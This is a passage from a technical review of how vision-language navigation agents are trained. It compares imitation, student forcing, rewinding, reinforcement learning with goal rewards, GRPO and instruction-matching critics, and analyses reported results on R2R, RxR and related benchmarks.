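3. After a failure, the program finds the furthest waypoint on the reference route that the agent had reached. It puts the agent back there and keeps the agent's own history up to that point, discarding everything later.
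4. A planner computes the moves from that waypoint to the goal, and the agent trains on them with the cross-entropy loss. The first moves count most, and the weights fall exponentially after that.
5. If there was no failure, the agent makes three more walks with some randomness, and the program updates it by reinforcement learning on all four.

In the terrace example, the agent returns to the sofa as if it had never gone out, and the label is the move towards the bedroom. The agent still learns from imperfect walks, because the history is partly its own, but it gets no practice in coming back from the terrace. The method partly returns to teacher forcing and gives up what student forcing was meant to add. It works well if the agent can learn to avoid nearly all serious mistakes. Otherwise, the agent will get lost in new buildings as often as before, with no training in how to recover.

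He and colleagues compared it with DAgger, starting both from the same pretrained vision-language model. The table shows the results on R2R-CE, the continuous version of R2R, in unseen buildings:

| Training | Success | SPL | Distance from goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0% | 0.505 | 4.87 m |
| DAgger | 57.1% | 0.507 | 4.87 m |
| Rewinding alone | 57.2% | 0.501 | 4.82 m |
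| Rewinding and reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 0.511 | 4.74 m |

On 1,839 episodes, the difference between the first and last success rates is about 11 episodes, and between DAgger and rewinding alone it is about two. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. He and colleagues attribute DAgger's small gain to the semantic conflict in its labels, but in their results DAgger did no harm, and rewinding alone lowered SPL slightly. BudVLN's clearer advantage is in compute, since it needed 27 GPU hours and DAgger needed 114.

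On RxR-CE, the whole method raised success from 52.9% to 56.1% and nDTW from 0.619 to 0.632, compared with the starting model's published figures. The nDTW result is the only route score He and colleagues report. They didn't test rewinding without reinforcement learning on this dataset, so the improvement in following the route can't be credited to rewinding alone.

CorrectNav, described in the previous section, is a reason to doubt that recovery labels do much damage. Its recovery paths lead from the mistake back to the reference route, which is what He and colleagues object to, yet removing them lowered its success. After three rounds it also did much better than BudVLN on both benchmarks, although the two differ in network and training data.

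The reinforcement learning in BudVLN also works against the aim of the rewinding. A successful walk earns 2 points plus an amount proportional to its SPL, minus a penalty for any remaining distance to the goal. In the ring, the shortcut would earn five times the SPL bonus of the walk that follows the instruction. The program would also count the shortcut as a success unless the check on the agent's heading caught it. This hardly matters on R2R, where the described route is the shortest, but the agent also trained on RxR, where it isn't.

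### Changing the instruction instead

A mismatch between the instruction and the agent's moves can also be repaired by changing the instruction. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) keeps the path the agent actually took and generates a new instruction to fit it, so no teacher has to find a way back. The agent that strayed onto the terrace would then train on something like "walk past the sofa and go out to the terrace", and its moves would be correct for that instruction.

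This depends on the quality of the generated instruction. The method shows the generator examples of expert instructions to keep its wording close to the training data. It also scores how well each instruction matches its walk and gives poor matches less weight in training. In a check of this score, the original expert instructions came out highest, which supports using it as a rough filter. But a generated instruction can score well overall and still have one turn wrong, which would teach the agent the wrong meaning for a word such as "left".

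### When a mistake changes the room

All these repairs assume that a program can find a correct way to continue from wherever the agent is, or put it back where it was. This is easy when the agent only walks, but much harder in household tasks, where the agent also picks up, opens, slices and heats things.

ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, gives the agent a goal and step-by-step instructions. A planning program with full knowledge of the scene produced the demonstrations. The baseline agents all learned by imitating these demonstrations, without student forcing, partly so that the images would always match the instructions. Student forcing would also have made labels harder to produce. In R2R, a new label needs only another run of a path search, but in ALFRED the planner would have to make a new plan from whatever state the agent had caused, and sometimes no plan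 exists. For example, if the task is to put a clean apple in the refrigerator and the agent slices the only apple in the kitchen, it can no longer complete the task.

The best of these baselines completed 4.0% of test tasks in familiar rooms, and none completed more than 0.5% in new ones, while people completed 91%. With so few successes, the results can't show how much of the failure came from training only on correct histories.

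*Breaking Down the Task* found a way to allow some student forcing. It uses TEACh, a dataset in which one participant directs another through household chores by dialogue, and starts from the observation that the room changes only when the agent handles an object. It therefore cuts each episode after every such action. This turns 5,475 training episodes, with an average of 77 actions, into 27,920 units of about five actions each. Within a unit the room stays the same, so the researchers could record images in advance at every point the agent can reach, in four directions and at four camera angles. Training on a unit then has three phases:

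1. The agent walks by its own predictions for at most five steps more than the demonstrated path. It may choose only navigation moves, and each label is the next move on the best path to the place where it must handle the object.
2. If the agent hasn't arrived by then, the program computes the best path from its current position and leads it there by teacher forcing.
3. The agent, now in the right place, learns the demonstrated action on the object.

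The agent practices recovering from wrong turns but not from wrong actions, so it never sees a kitchen in which it has sliced the wrong thing. A shortest-path teacher provides the labels, but they conflict less with the dialogue here because a typical direction, such as that the plate is on the counter, gives the destination but not the route.

The researchers trained three networks on the units, each with and without the student-forcing phase. With the phase, success in unseen rooms rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, from 6.3% to 7.5% and from 5.1% to 6.4%. With 2,175 test episodes, each gain is two standard errors or less, but all three networks improved in both unseen and seen rooms. They used only one random seed, so some of the difference could still be luck in training.

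Success weighted by path length rose for all three networks in seen rooms, but for only two in unseen rooms, where the third stayed at 1.7%. *Breaking Down the Task* takes the improvement as a sign that the agents follow the demonstrated path more faithfully. But the measure depends only on the length of the path, so an agent that went round the other side of the kitchen table in the same number of steps would get the same score.

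## What does a reward for reaching the goal teach?

All the training methods described so far need a correct move for every place the agent visits, and that move is hard to define when the agent is off the route. Reinforcement learning instead scores the agent's own path, and most researchers have based this score on how close the agent came to the goal.

### From a score to an update

Each move in a rollout can earn a reward, positive or negative, and the sum of the rewards is the return. Training tries to raise the expected return J, which is the average return over all the walks w that the policy could make, weighted by their probability P(w):

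J = Σ P(w) · R(w)

The return R(w) comes from the building and the goal, so the program can't differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. But it can differentiate P(w). The gradient of P(w) equals P(w) times the gradient of log P(w), so the gradient of J is again an average over walks:

∇J = average of R(w) · ∇ log P(w)

A program can estimate this average from a few sampled rollouts. Moves on the R2R graph never fail, so log P(w) is just the sum of log π(a | h, I) over the moves in the walk. Each move therefore contributes

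loss = −R · log π(a | h, I).

This is the cross-entropy loss of imitation learning, except that the label is the move the agent sampled and the loss is weighted by the return. A high return trains the policy toward the moves it sampled, as a demonstration would, and a negative return trains it away from them. Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1989 paper that discussed teacher forcing, published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In practice, R usually includes only the rewards that come after the move, since a move can't affect earlier rewards.

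In the doorway example, the policy gives probabilities of 0.6 to the kitchen, 0.3 to the hallway and 0.1 to stopping. Suppose that walks through the kitchen earn 2 on average, walks through the hallway earn 5, and stopping in the doorway earns nothing. If the agent samples the kitchen and earns 2, the update makes the kitchen more probable, although the hallway is the better choice. Training corrects this only over many walks, because the hallway's larger return produces a larger update each time the agent samples it.

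Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise. The policy's average return in the doorway is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.7. Relative to this baseline, the kitchen scores −0.7, the hallway +2.3 and stopping −2.7, so each update now pushes the sampled move's probability in the right direction. The baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and pushing on every move with the same weight therefore has no net effect.

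In actor-critic methods, a second network, the critic, provides the baseline by estimating the expected return from the agent's current location and history. The policy, or actor, trains on the advantage, which is the actual return minus this estimate.

Even with a good critic, a return contains less information than a label. In the doorway, a label identifies which of three moves is right. A return gives evidence only about the move the agent sampled, and it depends on every choice the agent made afterwards.

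### Earlier uses of rewards for following instructions

Researchers used policy gradients for instruction following well before R2R. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) trained a simple log-linear model to carry out Windows troubleshooting guides and game tutorials. The system executed the actions the model chose and received a reward. The method rivalled supervised learning with few or no annotated examples. Rewards are attractive mainly because nobody has to write down the correct actions.

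*Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) uses a simulated table of 20 blocks and instructions such as "Place Toyota block just to the right of The SRI Block". At each step, the agent picks one of 81 actions based on a camera image and the text, and a task takes about 15 steps. The basic reward is +1 for stopping in the right state, −1 for stopping in the wrong state or trying an impossible move, and a small penalty for every other step.

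An untrained agent almost never receives the +1. If it picks among 81 actions at random, it produces any particular sequence of 15 actions about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. Misra and colleagues report that the agent receives mostly negative rewards early in training, and that its policy quickly settles on one poor way of acting. They added a term that rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions, and used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards based on demonstrations or goal positions.

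With feedback after each action, the agent could learn from its immediate reward alone, which needs less data than learning from whole returns. The final distance between the blocks and their intended positions was 24% smaller than with supervised learning and 34 to 39% smaller than with common forms of reinforcement learning.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) used rewards to train an agent on R2R so that it would also learn outside the demonstrated paths. Their agent has a learned model of the environment that predicts the next reward and the features of the next view. Before each real move, the agent uses this model to simulate several short walks, which help it choose the move.

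They combined the supervised and reinforcement objectives, starting with supervision alone and shifting weight towards rewards during training. Tan and colleagues list this agent's test success rate as 25.3%, compared with 20.4% for the original R2R agent. The simulated walks and the rewards both contributed to the difference, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

### The distance terms cancel

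The reward in *Look Before You Leap* was the distance gained by each move. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, used the same term with a bonus for success, and this became the usual goal reward. Let d_t be the distance to the goal, in metres, after t moves:

- A move earns d_t − d_(t+1), which is positive if the agent gets closer to the goal and negative if it moves away.
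- "Stop" earns 1 if the agent is within 3 m of the goal and 0 otherwise.

If the agent stops after T moves, the distance rewards add up to

(d_0 − d_1) + (d_1 − d_2) + … + (d_(T−1) − d_T) = d_0 − d_T.

Every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The return is d_0 − d_T, plus 1 if the agent succeeds. The starting distance d_0 is the same for every walk for the same instruction, so the return depends only on where the agent stops. An agent that starts 10 m from the goal and stops 2 m away gets a return of 10 − 2 + 1 = 9, whether it walked straight there or went through every room on the floor.

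In the ring-shaped building, the shortcut from viewpoint 0 to viewpoint 5 earns 4 for the move and 1 for stopping, a total of 5. The walk that the instruction describes takes two steps away from the goal, at −4 each, and then three steps toward it, at +4 each. With the 1 for stopping, it also earns 5, so training on these returns does not favor either walk.

Most agents, however, train on discounted returns, which multiply each reward by a factor γ for every move before it. Wang, Huang and colleagues used γ = 0.95. The shortcut then earns 4 + 0.95 = 4.95. The described walk earns −4 − 3.80 + 3.61 + 3.43 + 3.26 + 0.77 = 3.27, because its losses come first and are discounted less than its gains.

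The exact size of this effect comes from rearranging the discounted sum:

d_0 − (1 − γ) · (d_1 + γ d_2 + … + γ^(T−2) d_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) d_T

The middle term penalizes the agent for every intermediate viewpoint, in proportion to its distance from the goal. On the described walk, the intermediate viewpoints are 8, 12, 8 and 4 m away, and the penalties total about 1.5. The bonus is also 0.18 smaller because the agent receives it four moves later than on the shortcut.

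The table shows returns for four walks in the ring. The last column uses the version from Tan and colleagues, who gave +3 for stopping within 3 m of the goal and −3 for stopping elsewhere, with a discount of 0.9.

| Walk | No discount | Discount 0.95 | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, stop | 5 | 4.95 | 6.70 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, stop | 5 | 3.27 | 2.95 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, stop | 0 | −0.76 | −3.41 |
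| stop at 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Under both discounted versions, the agent that covers 16 of the 20 described metres scores lower than one that never moves. With a discount of 0, only the next reward would count, so an agent at viewpoint 0 would compare +4 for the shortcut with −4 for the first move of the instruction.

A small change would remove most of this bias. If each move earned d_t − γ d_(t+1), the intermediate distances would cancel in the discounted sum, leaving d_0 − γ^T d_T. With γ = 0.95, the shortcut would still earn 4.95, and the described walk would earn 4.77. The remaining difference comes from the delayed bonus. This reward would make the two walks nearly equal, but it still would not favour the described one.

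On R2R, the described route is also a shortest path, so discounting doesn't discourage the agent from following it. Discounting can discourage the agent from following the joined routes of R4R, and if a route ends where it starts, an agent that stops immediately gets the highest possible discounted return.

Wang, Huang and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They pointed out that a reward for success does not depend on whether the agent followed the instruction or reached the goal by a random path, and that a walk which follows the instruction well but stops slightly early counts as a failure. They therefore added a reward from a matching critic, a network that scores how well the walk matches the instruction.

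A goal reward can still teach an agent to use the instruction. The agent doesn't know where the goal is, and in a new building the instruction is its main evidence. If following the described route is the most reliable way to find the goal, an agent that learns to reach the goal more often will also follow the route more often. But the reward doesn't train it to use phrases that don't help it find the goal.

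### Why rewards alone fail

Tan and colleagues trained the same network in three ways: by teacher forcing, by reinforcement learning with a critic, and by a mixture of the two.

| Training | Seen success | Unseen success | Unseen SPL | Unseen distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.4% | 43.6% | 0.40 | 9.2 m |
| Reinforcement alone | 22.0% | 24.0% | 0.03 | 73.8 m |
| Mixture | 55.3% | 46.5% | 0.43 | 9.4 m |

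The agent trained only by reinforcement walked 73.8 m on average, nearly eight times the average shortest path. Neighbouring viewpoints are about 2.25 m apart, so that is about 33 moves, and Tan and colleagues capped walks at 35 actions. The agent therefore hardly ever chose to stop, and its 24% success rate probably counts walks that happened to be near the goal when they reached the limit.

They don't explain the long walks, but their reward may be the cause. An untrained agent stops at random, usually far from the goal, and loses 3 points each time, which makes it less likely to stop. Walking on postpones the penalty, and with a discount factor of 0.9 per move, a 3-point loss 34 moves later counts as only 0.08. Once the agent has learnt not to stop, it rarely receives the +3 for stopping in the right place, so it has little chance to learn that stopping can be right. Misra and colleagues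 described a similar collapse with their blocks.

The distance rewards don't prevent this. They give the agent feedback on every move, but a detour reduces the total reward only a little if the agent later comes back, and extra steps carry no other penalty.

### Mixing labels and rewards

The mixture adds the two losses:

L = L_RL + λ · L_IL

For each instruction, the agent makes two walks with the same weights. The first uses teacher forcing and gives L_IL. In the second, the agent samples its own moves and trains on rewards, which gives L_RL. The constant λ sets how much the labels count.

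The teacher-forced walks keep giving the agent examples of correct stopping even if its own walks contain none. Tan and colleagues compare the imitation loss to a language model over sequences of moves, since it keeps the agent's walks close to ordinary routes much as a language model keeps generated text close to ordinary sentences.

Wang, Huang and colleagues instead use a warm start, training the agent on demonstrations before switching to rewards. By then the agent already reaches the goal in many episodes, so the positive reward is no longer rare. MIXER, a text-generation method from Ranzato and colleagues' work on exposure bias, splits each sequence, using labels for the first k steps and rewards for the rest.

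The mixture gained 2.9 points over imitation alone in unseen buildings, about two standard errors if the 2,349 episodes are independent, and 6.9 points in the training buildings. Student forcing also helped more in the training buildings, but it lengthened the walks, whereas reinforcement barely did. With reinforcement, the efficiency of successful walks (SPL divided by SR) stayed at about 0.92.

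The final agent gained more from extra training data than from rewards. Tan and colleagues also trained it on synthetic instructions in altered copies of the training buildings, hiding the same image features throughout each copy to imitate a new building. This raised success in unseen buildings by another 5.7 points, twice the gain from reinforcement.

### Do rewards correct a misleading teacher?

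Tan and colleagues argue that the teacher's route, though the shortest, may not be the one in the instruction, so imitation biases the agent towards the teacher's moves. They credit the mixture of imitation and rewards with overcoming these misleading moves.

Their experiment doesn't support this explanation well. Their imitation agent learns by teacher forcing, so during training it never leaves the shortest path, which is the reference route in R2R. The labels could mislead only where two paths are equally short or where the instruction itself is wrong.

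The reward doesn't depend on the described route either, only on the distance to the goal and where the agent stops. In the ring, the shortcut would earn a return of 6.70, more than twice the 2.95 for the described walk. If the teacher's moves were misleading, this reward would usually favour the same wrong route.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A shortest-path label counts every other move as wrong, including a move that the instruction describes. An undiscounted goal reward is the same for every walk that reaches the goal, so it doesn't penalise the described route. If the imitation loss used the reference route, it could then teach the agent to prefer that route. But Tan and colleagues discounted by 0.9, so their reward would favour the shortest path whenever the described route was longer.

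The mixture also gives the agent practice on its own mistakes, which is a simpler explanation for the gain. Li and colleagues (2019) and Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) gained at least as much over teacher forcing by training the agent on labels from its own walks, though with different networks. Tan and colleagues didn't train an agent this way, so their results can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the practice. They also didn't report how closely the agents kept to the route.

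### Scoring walks against each other

Recent work with large models mostly uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models on mathematics. It replaces the critic with a comparison between several attempts at the same task. For navigation, it can work as follows:

1. The agent makes G separate walks from the same starting point with the same instruction.
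2. The program gives each walk i a reward r_i.
3. It computes each walk's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. It raises the probability of the moves in walks with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in walks with a negative one.
5. It limits how far each update can go. Once the ratio of a move's new probability to its old one passes 1 + ε, a further increase earns nothing more. With ε = 0.2, for example, a move with a probability of 0.3 gains nothing from rising beyond 0.36.

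The method uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no second network to estimate one, which saves a lot of memory with a model of several billion parameters. Some versions also penalize the model for drifting away from what it was before reinforcement learning.

Suppose the agent takes the four walks in the table for the ring, with undiscounted goal rewards of 5, 5, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 2.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO reinforces the shortcut and the described walk equally.

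If all the walks in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. This is why an overly certain policy trains badly, as Li, Zhang and colleagues found with GN0. A walk's advantage also depends on the other walks in its group. If the reward includes SPL, a successful walk along a long described route has a negative advantage in a group where the other walks took the shortcut, so training makes that walk less likely.

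BudVLN, the rewinding method of He and colleagues, uses GRPO with such a reward.

### Rewarding agreement with the expert

GRPO is only a way of using rewards, so what a model learns from it depends on the reward. *VLN-R1* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to vision-language models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The model receives the instruction and video frames from the agent's camera and writes out the next six actions, each a short forward step, a turn or a stop. It first learns from 1.8 million expert samples with the cross-entropy loss, then from 20,000 samples with reinforcement learning, generating eight answers for each.

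Unlike the goal reward, the reward in *VLN-R1* compares the answer with the expert's next six actions:

R = Σ γ^k · [action k matches the expert's], for k = 0 to 5

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and γ gives earlier actions more weight. With γ = 0.5, for example, a six-action answer with only the first three actions right earns 1.75, while one with only the first action wrong earns 0.97. If all the actions counted equally, the rewards would be 3 and 5. The weighting makes sense because a wrong first action can put the agent in a place where the other five actions are no longer the right ones.

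The samples come from recorded expert routes, and the agent doesn't carry out its answers during training, so it never sees the results of its own mistakes. It still learns to imitate the expert, with rewards replacing the cross-entropy loss.

In unseen buildings on R2R-CE, this reinforcement learning stage raised the larger model's success rate from 24.9% to 30.2% and its SPL from 0.18 to 0.22. On RxR-CE, success rose from 19.5% to 22.3%. With equal weights for all six actions, success on R2R-CE was 25.0%, almost the same as before this stage, and with an all-or-nothing reward it fell to 23.8%.

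Qi and colleagues report success, path length and distance from the goal, but not how closely the agent followed the route. Their reward might have improved this, since it favours the expert's actions on the described route, but their results can't show whether it did.

### Rewarding only the end of the walk

In *ActiveVLN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let the agent carry out its own actions in the simulator during training and reward it at the end of each walk. They start with a 3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate about 170,000 expert trajectories. In the reinforcement stage, the model makes four walks for each of 8,000 instructions and trains on them with GRPO.

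An agent receives up to 15 points for a successful walk, depending on its final distance from the goal, and none for a failure. The published formula multiplies 15 by the remaining distance divided by 3 m, so an agent that stops 2.9 m away would receive 14.5 points and one that stops exactly at the goal would receive none. Zhang and colleagues say the term encourages the agent to keep approaching the goal, so the training program presumably used a version in which the reward falls with distance.

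The reward has no step-by-step distance terms and no discount, so the shortcut and the described walk in the ring would earn the same. The expert's route affects the reward only indirectly, because the program stops any walk that becomes more than twice as long as the expert's and counts it as a failure. Stopping these walks early saved about 10% of the time spent collecting walks.

The table compares this training with DAgger from the same starting model, in unseen buildings on R2R-CE.

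| Training | Success | SPL | Efficiency of successful walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.5% | 0.337 | 0.88 |
| Imitation, then DAgger | 45.4% | 0.415 | 0.91 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 50.1% | 0.437 | 0.87 |

Reinforcement added 11.6 points to imitation and DAgger added 6.9, over half as much. The 4.7-point difference is about three standard errors if the 1,839 episodes are independent. The difference may come from rewarding any walk that reaches the goal, including ones an expert would not have labelled. Reinforcement also took less time, 20 hours against 26, but DAgger's successful walks were slightly more direct.

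The gain also depended on whether the model's input included its earlier actions. The main version receives them with the images in one long sequence. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version that predicts each action from the instruction and images alone, reinforcement learning raised its success rate only from 39.7% to 40.3%. They attribute the difference to the long sequence, which lets training use the result of a walk to adjust all the actions that led to it.

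The evidence on whether an agent trained with rewards follows the instruction is mixed. In one example, the imitation agent misses a left turn around a brown couch and gets stuck, while the agent trained with rewards takes the turn and reaches the goal. But Zhang and colleagues show walks that leave the expert's route and still reach the goal. They present these as a benefit of exploration, though leaving the route might be a problem for a person who wanted the robot to avoid a particular room.

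On RxR-CE, where the described routes are often not the shortest, success rose from 41.0% to 50.7%. The final agent's nDTW was 0.581, but Zhang and colleagues do not report its nDTW before reinforcement learning, so the effect on fidelity to the route is unknown. StreamVLN, which was trained on more data, scored 0.619.

They also tried adding nDTW to the reward. In a comparison on R2R-CE without some of the final method's sampling rules, success fell from 48.1% to 46.3% when nDTW supplied a quarter of the possible reward, and to 44.4% when it supplied half. They conclude that too much weight on the route can interfere with reaching the goal. SPL hardly changed, however, at 0.41 without nDTW and 0.40 with it, so successful walks became more direct, with their efficiency rising from 0.84 to 0.91. They don't report nDTW for these agents, although the extra reward was meant to improve it.

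### Changing the reward with the dataset

*ETP-R1* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses different rewards for R2R-CE and RxR-CE. Its agent is much smaller, with half a billion parameters. It builds a map of waypoints from panoramic images and chooses where to go next, while a separate controller handles the turns and steps. After pretraining and a DAgger stage, the agent trains with GRPO on groups of eight walks.

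On R2R-CE, the reward is

R = [stopped within 1.5 m of the goal] + SPL − d/6,

where d is the final distance from the goal. In the ring, the shortcut would earn 2 and the described walk 1.2. A group made up only of successful walks would then push the agent towards the shortcut. Ye and colleagues avoid this on RxR-CE, noting that SPL would reward the agent for taking shortcuts there. Their reward for that dataset is

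R = nDTW + SDTW + gSPL − d/6.

SDTW is nDTW for successful walks and zero for failures. gSPL is SPL with the length of the reference route in place of the shortest distance. Ye and colleagues say that gSPL rewards efficient walks that still follow the instruction, but it only stops penalizing them. If the program puts the reference length directly into the SPL formula, the described walk in the ring and the shortcut both score 20/20, because a walk shorter than the reference can't score above 1. Only nDTW and SDTW score the two walks differently.

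| Unseen buildings | After DAgger | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE success | 63% | 65% |
| R2R-CE SPL | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| RxR-CE success | 58.3% | 59.9% |
| RxR-CE SPL | 0.482 | 0.490 |
| RxR-CE nDTW | 0.638 | 0.653 |
| RxR-CE SDTW | 0.485 | 0.504 |

The gains are much smaller than in *ActiveVLN*. One likely reason is that this agent had already trained on its own mistakes during DAgger, while the *ActiveVLN* agent had only imitated experts. On R2R-CE, a gain of 2 points is little more than one standard error.

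The GRPO agent also trained on extra data in this comparison. Ye and colleagues used 90% of the instructions for DAgger and kept the other 10% for GRPO. They didn't continue DAgger on that 10%, so some of the gain may come from new instructions rather than from rewards.

The gain from GRPO depended largely on its settings. Ye and colleagues left dropout on while the agent sampled its eight walks, which made the walks more varied by switching off random parts of the network. Without dropout, success on R2R-CE fell from 65.4% to 63.8%. Flattening the probabilities to make the agent's choices more random gave 63.5%, about the same as before GRPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model responded to the flattening by becoming more certain, without learning anything new about navigation.

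Of these three groups, only Ye and colleagues report a route score before and after reinforcement learning, and only on RxR-CE. Dividing SDTW by SR gives the average nDTW of successful walks, which rose from 0.833 to 0.841. About half of the rise in overall nDTW came from more walks succeeding, and the other half from walks following the route more closely. This small improvement came from a reward that includes the route, so it isn't evidence that a reward for reaching the goal teaches an agent to follow the route.

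## Does a reward for matching the instruction work?

Wang, Huang and colleagues combined the goal reward with the reward from their matching critic. They called the method Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, or RCM, because it compares language with images.

### Reconstructing the instruction from the walk

The matching critic reverses the agent's task. It takes a walk, as a sequence of views and moves, and produces an instruction one word at a time, with a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Fried and colleagues had used nearly the same design to write synthetic instructions. RCM uses only the probabilities. If the words a person wrote are probable given the walk, the walk probably fits them.

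Wang, Huang and colleagues first trained the critic on the R2R demonstrations, each of which pairs a human instruction with its reference route. They then froze the critic's weights and used it to score the agent's walks.

The probability of a whole instruction is the product of its word probabilities, which is tiny even for a good match. With 29 words at 0.5 each, it is about two in a billion. The researchers therefore normalise by the length of the instruction. They don't give the formula, but their published scores lie between 0.17 and 0.54, which fits an average per word, such as the geometric mean:

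score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Take the instruction "turn left at the piano", with invented probabilities for two walks:

| Walk | turn | left | at | the | piano | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left at the piano | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Turns right into a kitchen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Only "left" and "piano" separate the walks. The other words are about as easy to predict from their neighbours whatever the agent did.

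### How much the score counts

After supervised learning on the demonstrations, training switches to reinforcement learning at a tenth of the learning rate. The weight on each sampled move is

A = R_goal + δ · score, with δ = 2.

R_goal is the discounted goal reward from that move onwards. The score is a single number for the whole walk, and every move gets the same one.

The goal reward gives one point per metre gained, while the matching reward is at most two points in total. The best and worst scores that Wang, Huang and colleagues report differ by 0.74 points after weighting, about the same as the reward for stopping three quarters of a metre closer to the goal.

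In the ring-shaped building, the matching reward is too small to change the outcome. With their discount of 0.95, the shortcut earns 4.95 and the described walk earns 3.27. The critic would have to score the described walk 0.84 higher than the shortcut to close that gap, but the printed scores differ by at most 0.37. With these settings, the matching reward could decide between walks that earn about the same goal reward, but it would seldom outweigh a shortcut.

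### What each reward added

Wang, Huang and colleagues removed the parts of their method one after another. In the last row of the table, they also replaced their network with an older design that attends to the words and the image separately.

| Training | Seen success | Unseen success | Unseen, passed within 3 m of goal | Unseen distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 67.4% | 42.5% | 51.9% | 14.8 m |
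| Goal reward only | 67.6% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 15.0 m |
| Supervised learning only | 66.9% | 37.7% | 46.5% | 14.8 m |
| Supervised learning only, older network | 66.4% | 35.7% | 44.8% | 14.5 m |

In unseen buildings, the matching reward added 1.9 points to the success rate, the goal reward 2.9 and the new network 2.0. The standard error of the difference between two agents on 2,349 episodes is about 1.4 points, even if the episodes are independent, so the matching reward's gain could be chance. In seen buildings, the matching reward made no difference.

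Wang, Huang and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that unseen buildings need more supervision because the agent hasn't explored them. But the critic gives its reward only during training, which takes place entirely in the training buildings. If the gain is real, the reward more likely made the agent rely a little more on the instruction and less on its memory of particular buildings, which would help only in unseen buildings.

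The path lengths show little sign that the matching reward made the agent follow the described routes more closely. The agent walked about 15 m with or without the reward, while the shortest path averages 9.5 m in these buildings. Its walks should have become shorter if the reward had kept it on the described routes.

### The laundry room

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction was to go down the stairs, turn left, go straight to the laundry room and wait there. The agent made the right moves but didn't recognise the laundry room, and it stopped 5.5 m from the goal. The critic scored this failure at 0.54 and a successful walk, up a staircase to a stop at the top, at 0.53.

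Averaging over words explains much of this. The instruction has 21 words, and most of them describe parts of the walk that went well. If the wrong ending made the word "laundry" 20 times less probable and changed nothing else, the geometric mean would fall by only 13%, so the same walk with the right ending would have scored about 0.62. After weighting, the mistake lowers the reward by about 0.17 points, while reaching the laundry room would have raised the goal reward by several points.

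The comparison is also weaker evidence against the reward than it looks, because the two scores belong to different instructions, and some instructions are easier to reconstruct than others, whatever the agent does. For training, it matters whether a walk that reached the laundry room would have scored higher than this one, and Wang, Huang and colleagues don't report that.

Wang, Huang and colleagues also wanted to give partial credit to a good walk that stops slightly early, and their other examples fit this intention:

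- An agent told to stop near some mannequins did nearly everything right and stopped 3.1 m away, just outside the limit. It scored 0.51.
- An agent that turned left too early and entered a bathroom instead of a bedroom ended 13.5 m away and scored 0.18.
- An agent that missed some red ropes at the start and set off along the wrong red carpet ended 19.6 m away and scored 0.17.

In both validation sets, successful walks scored higher on average than failed ones. The critic therefore seems able to tell a mostly correct walk from a lost one, but much worse at judging the last few metres.

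### Copying its own best walks

The critic needs no goal location, so it can also score walks in a building where nobody has marked the correct routes. Wang, Huang and colleagues used this for what they call self-supervised imitation learning:

1. The agent makes ten walks for the same instruction, sampling its moves.
2. The critic scores all ten, and the program stores the walk with the highest score.
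3. The agent trains on the stored walk as if it were a demonstration. The loss for each move is −score · log π(a | h, I), so better matches count more.

After the training with rewards, they applied it in two settings. In one, the agent practised on the ordinary training instructions, and in the other it practised in the test buildings without being told where the goals were.

| Agent | Test success | SPL | Distance walked | Efficiency of successful walks |
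|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCM | 43.1% | 0.35 | 15.22 m | 0.81 |
| RCM, then copying on the training set | 43.0% | 0.38 | 11.97 m | 0.88 |
| RCM, then copying in the test buildings | 60.5% | 0.59 | 9.48 m | 0.98 |

On the training set, copying made the walks shorter without making them more successful. The critic may give low scores to walks with detours, since every route it trained on was a shortest path, and that would explain the result. But copying a fixed walk should also make the agent more decisive, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

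The third row isn't comparable with ordinary test results because the agent had already been in the buildings, apparently with the test instructions. The 9.48 m path length leaves out its ten practice walks per instruction, which total about 150 m. Fried and colleagues' agent had a similar advantage when it used beam search, which compares many candidate routes before committing to one. Its success rate on the test set was 53.5%, but its SPL was 0.01 because SPL counted the 1,257 m it walked per instruction.

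The third row is nevertheless the best evidence that the critic's score contains information about routes. The simulator gave the agent no rewards in the test buildings, so the critic was the only source of feedback, and success rose by 17.4 points. During ordinary training the same critic added at most 1.9 points, probably because the goal reward already gave the agent more precise feedback than the critic could.

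Copying also roughly halved RCM's gap between seen and unseen buildings, from 24.9 points to 11.7. Wang, Huang and colleagues report a drop from 30.7 points, but that figure is for the older network trained only with supervised learning.

### No measure of the route

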